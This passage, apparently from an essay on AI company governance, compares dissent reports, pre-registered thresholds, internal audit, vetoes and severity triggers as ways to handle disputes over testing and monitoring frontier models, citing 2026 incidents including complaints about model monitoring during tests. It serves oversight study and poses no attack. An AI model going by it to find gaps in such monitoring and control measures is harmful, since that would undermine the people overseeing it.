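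Someone has to write the dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines whether or not anyone disagrees, which avoids the problem of employees being afraid to speak. But assigned dissent may be weaker than genuine dissent. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups came up with more original solutions when a member truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. One possible improvement, based on Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for opposed advocates, is to reward the writer for finding a real flaw. Neither Bu nor IT之家 mentions such a reward.

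A company can avoid some disputes by agreeing on what a result would mean before anyone has seen it. Another STREAM criterion requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered this with an outsider in advance. The fictional company told the two government institutes beforehand that it would raise the rating if at least three of five conditions were met. A product manager who has accepted such a rule will find it harder to explain away a bad result a week before the launch. Developers can set such rules only for dangers they already know how to test for, which excludes much of what happened in the summer of 2026.

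### Internal audit

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the idea to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The research and product teams that create a risk are responsible for managing it. Separate risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report directly to the board.

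In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that auditors could discover safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and be a point of contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that audits create friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

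Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to complain about how the company monitored new models during tests, and an auditor would have been well suited to handle that complaint. Whether the monitoring was done properly was a factual question, and an auditor with access could probably have answered it in a few weeks. The auditor would have reported to the board rather than to executives who wanted the tests to move quickly. But an auditor could not have helped on June 27, when staff needed advice within hours.

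WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows why the reporting line matters. In 2002 its chief financial officer asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to postpone an audit. She took her concerns to the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting. But nobody has written rules for a safe training run comparable to the agreed rules accountants have for what a correct set of books looks like.

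The record in banking is much less encouraging. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the "three lines of defence" model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities, and staff in risk, compliance and audit often lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the profits. AI safety staff could also lack the status to challenge the researchers behind a successful model.

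Internal audit was limited at most of the AI developers that Stelling and colleagues scored. Microsoft received the highest mark, 50%, because it includes its AI framework in its general audit procedures. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received 25%. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. It is hard to do both, since an officer who has approved a training run can't independently check that approval.

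OpenAI's September guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the claims in a safety case. According to Mowshowitz, the company also says the work of its new outside assessors complements its safety cases. Outside assessors don't replace internal auditors, who would stay after a four-month assessment ended and could check whether managers had fixed anything.

### Missing information or differing stakes?

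| Arrangement | Effect on missing information | Effect on differing stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case with vetoes | Good, if the author consults other teams | Strong, the most cautious reviewer decides |
| Independent technical authority | Good, if it can order an investigation | Strong, it has no launch date to protect |
| Default pause | Gives staff time to learn more | Strong, doubt favours caution |
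| Severity triggers | Strong, staff must report what they see | Weak |
| Named decision-maker | Weak | Ends the dispute without changing anyone's mind |
| Recorded dissent | Good for those who read the record | Modest, overruling becomes riskier |
| Internal audit | Good but slow | Modest, the board hears directly |

Severity triggers look like the best remedy for what went wrong in May 2026, when one team had an important fact and no clear duty to report it. They are also among the least disruptive remedies, because reporting an observation disrupts work much less than halting a test. They would have done little for the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring, because the executives already had the information. A technical authority that could block unmonitored tests might have changed the outcome, because it would have taken the decision away from people working to a timetable.

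The two kinds of arrangement also depend on each other. A head of safety with a veto can't use it well if nobody tells her what the agents have been doing. A team that reports everything it sees may give up if the person who receives its reports always decides to continue.

Arrangements that deal with stakes mostly work by choosing whose threshold for acting counts, and so far companies have chosen among their own people. Someone who counted all the harm to outsiders would act at a lower probability than either the manager or the lawyer in the earlier example. A company could assign its technical authority or its auditors to count that harm, but it would still appoint and pay them.
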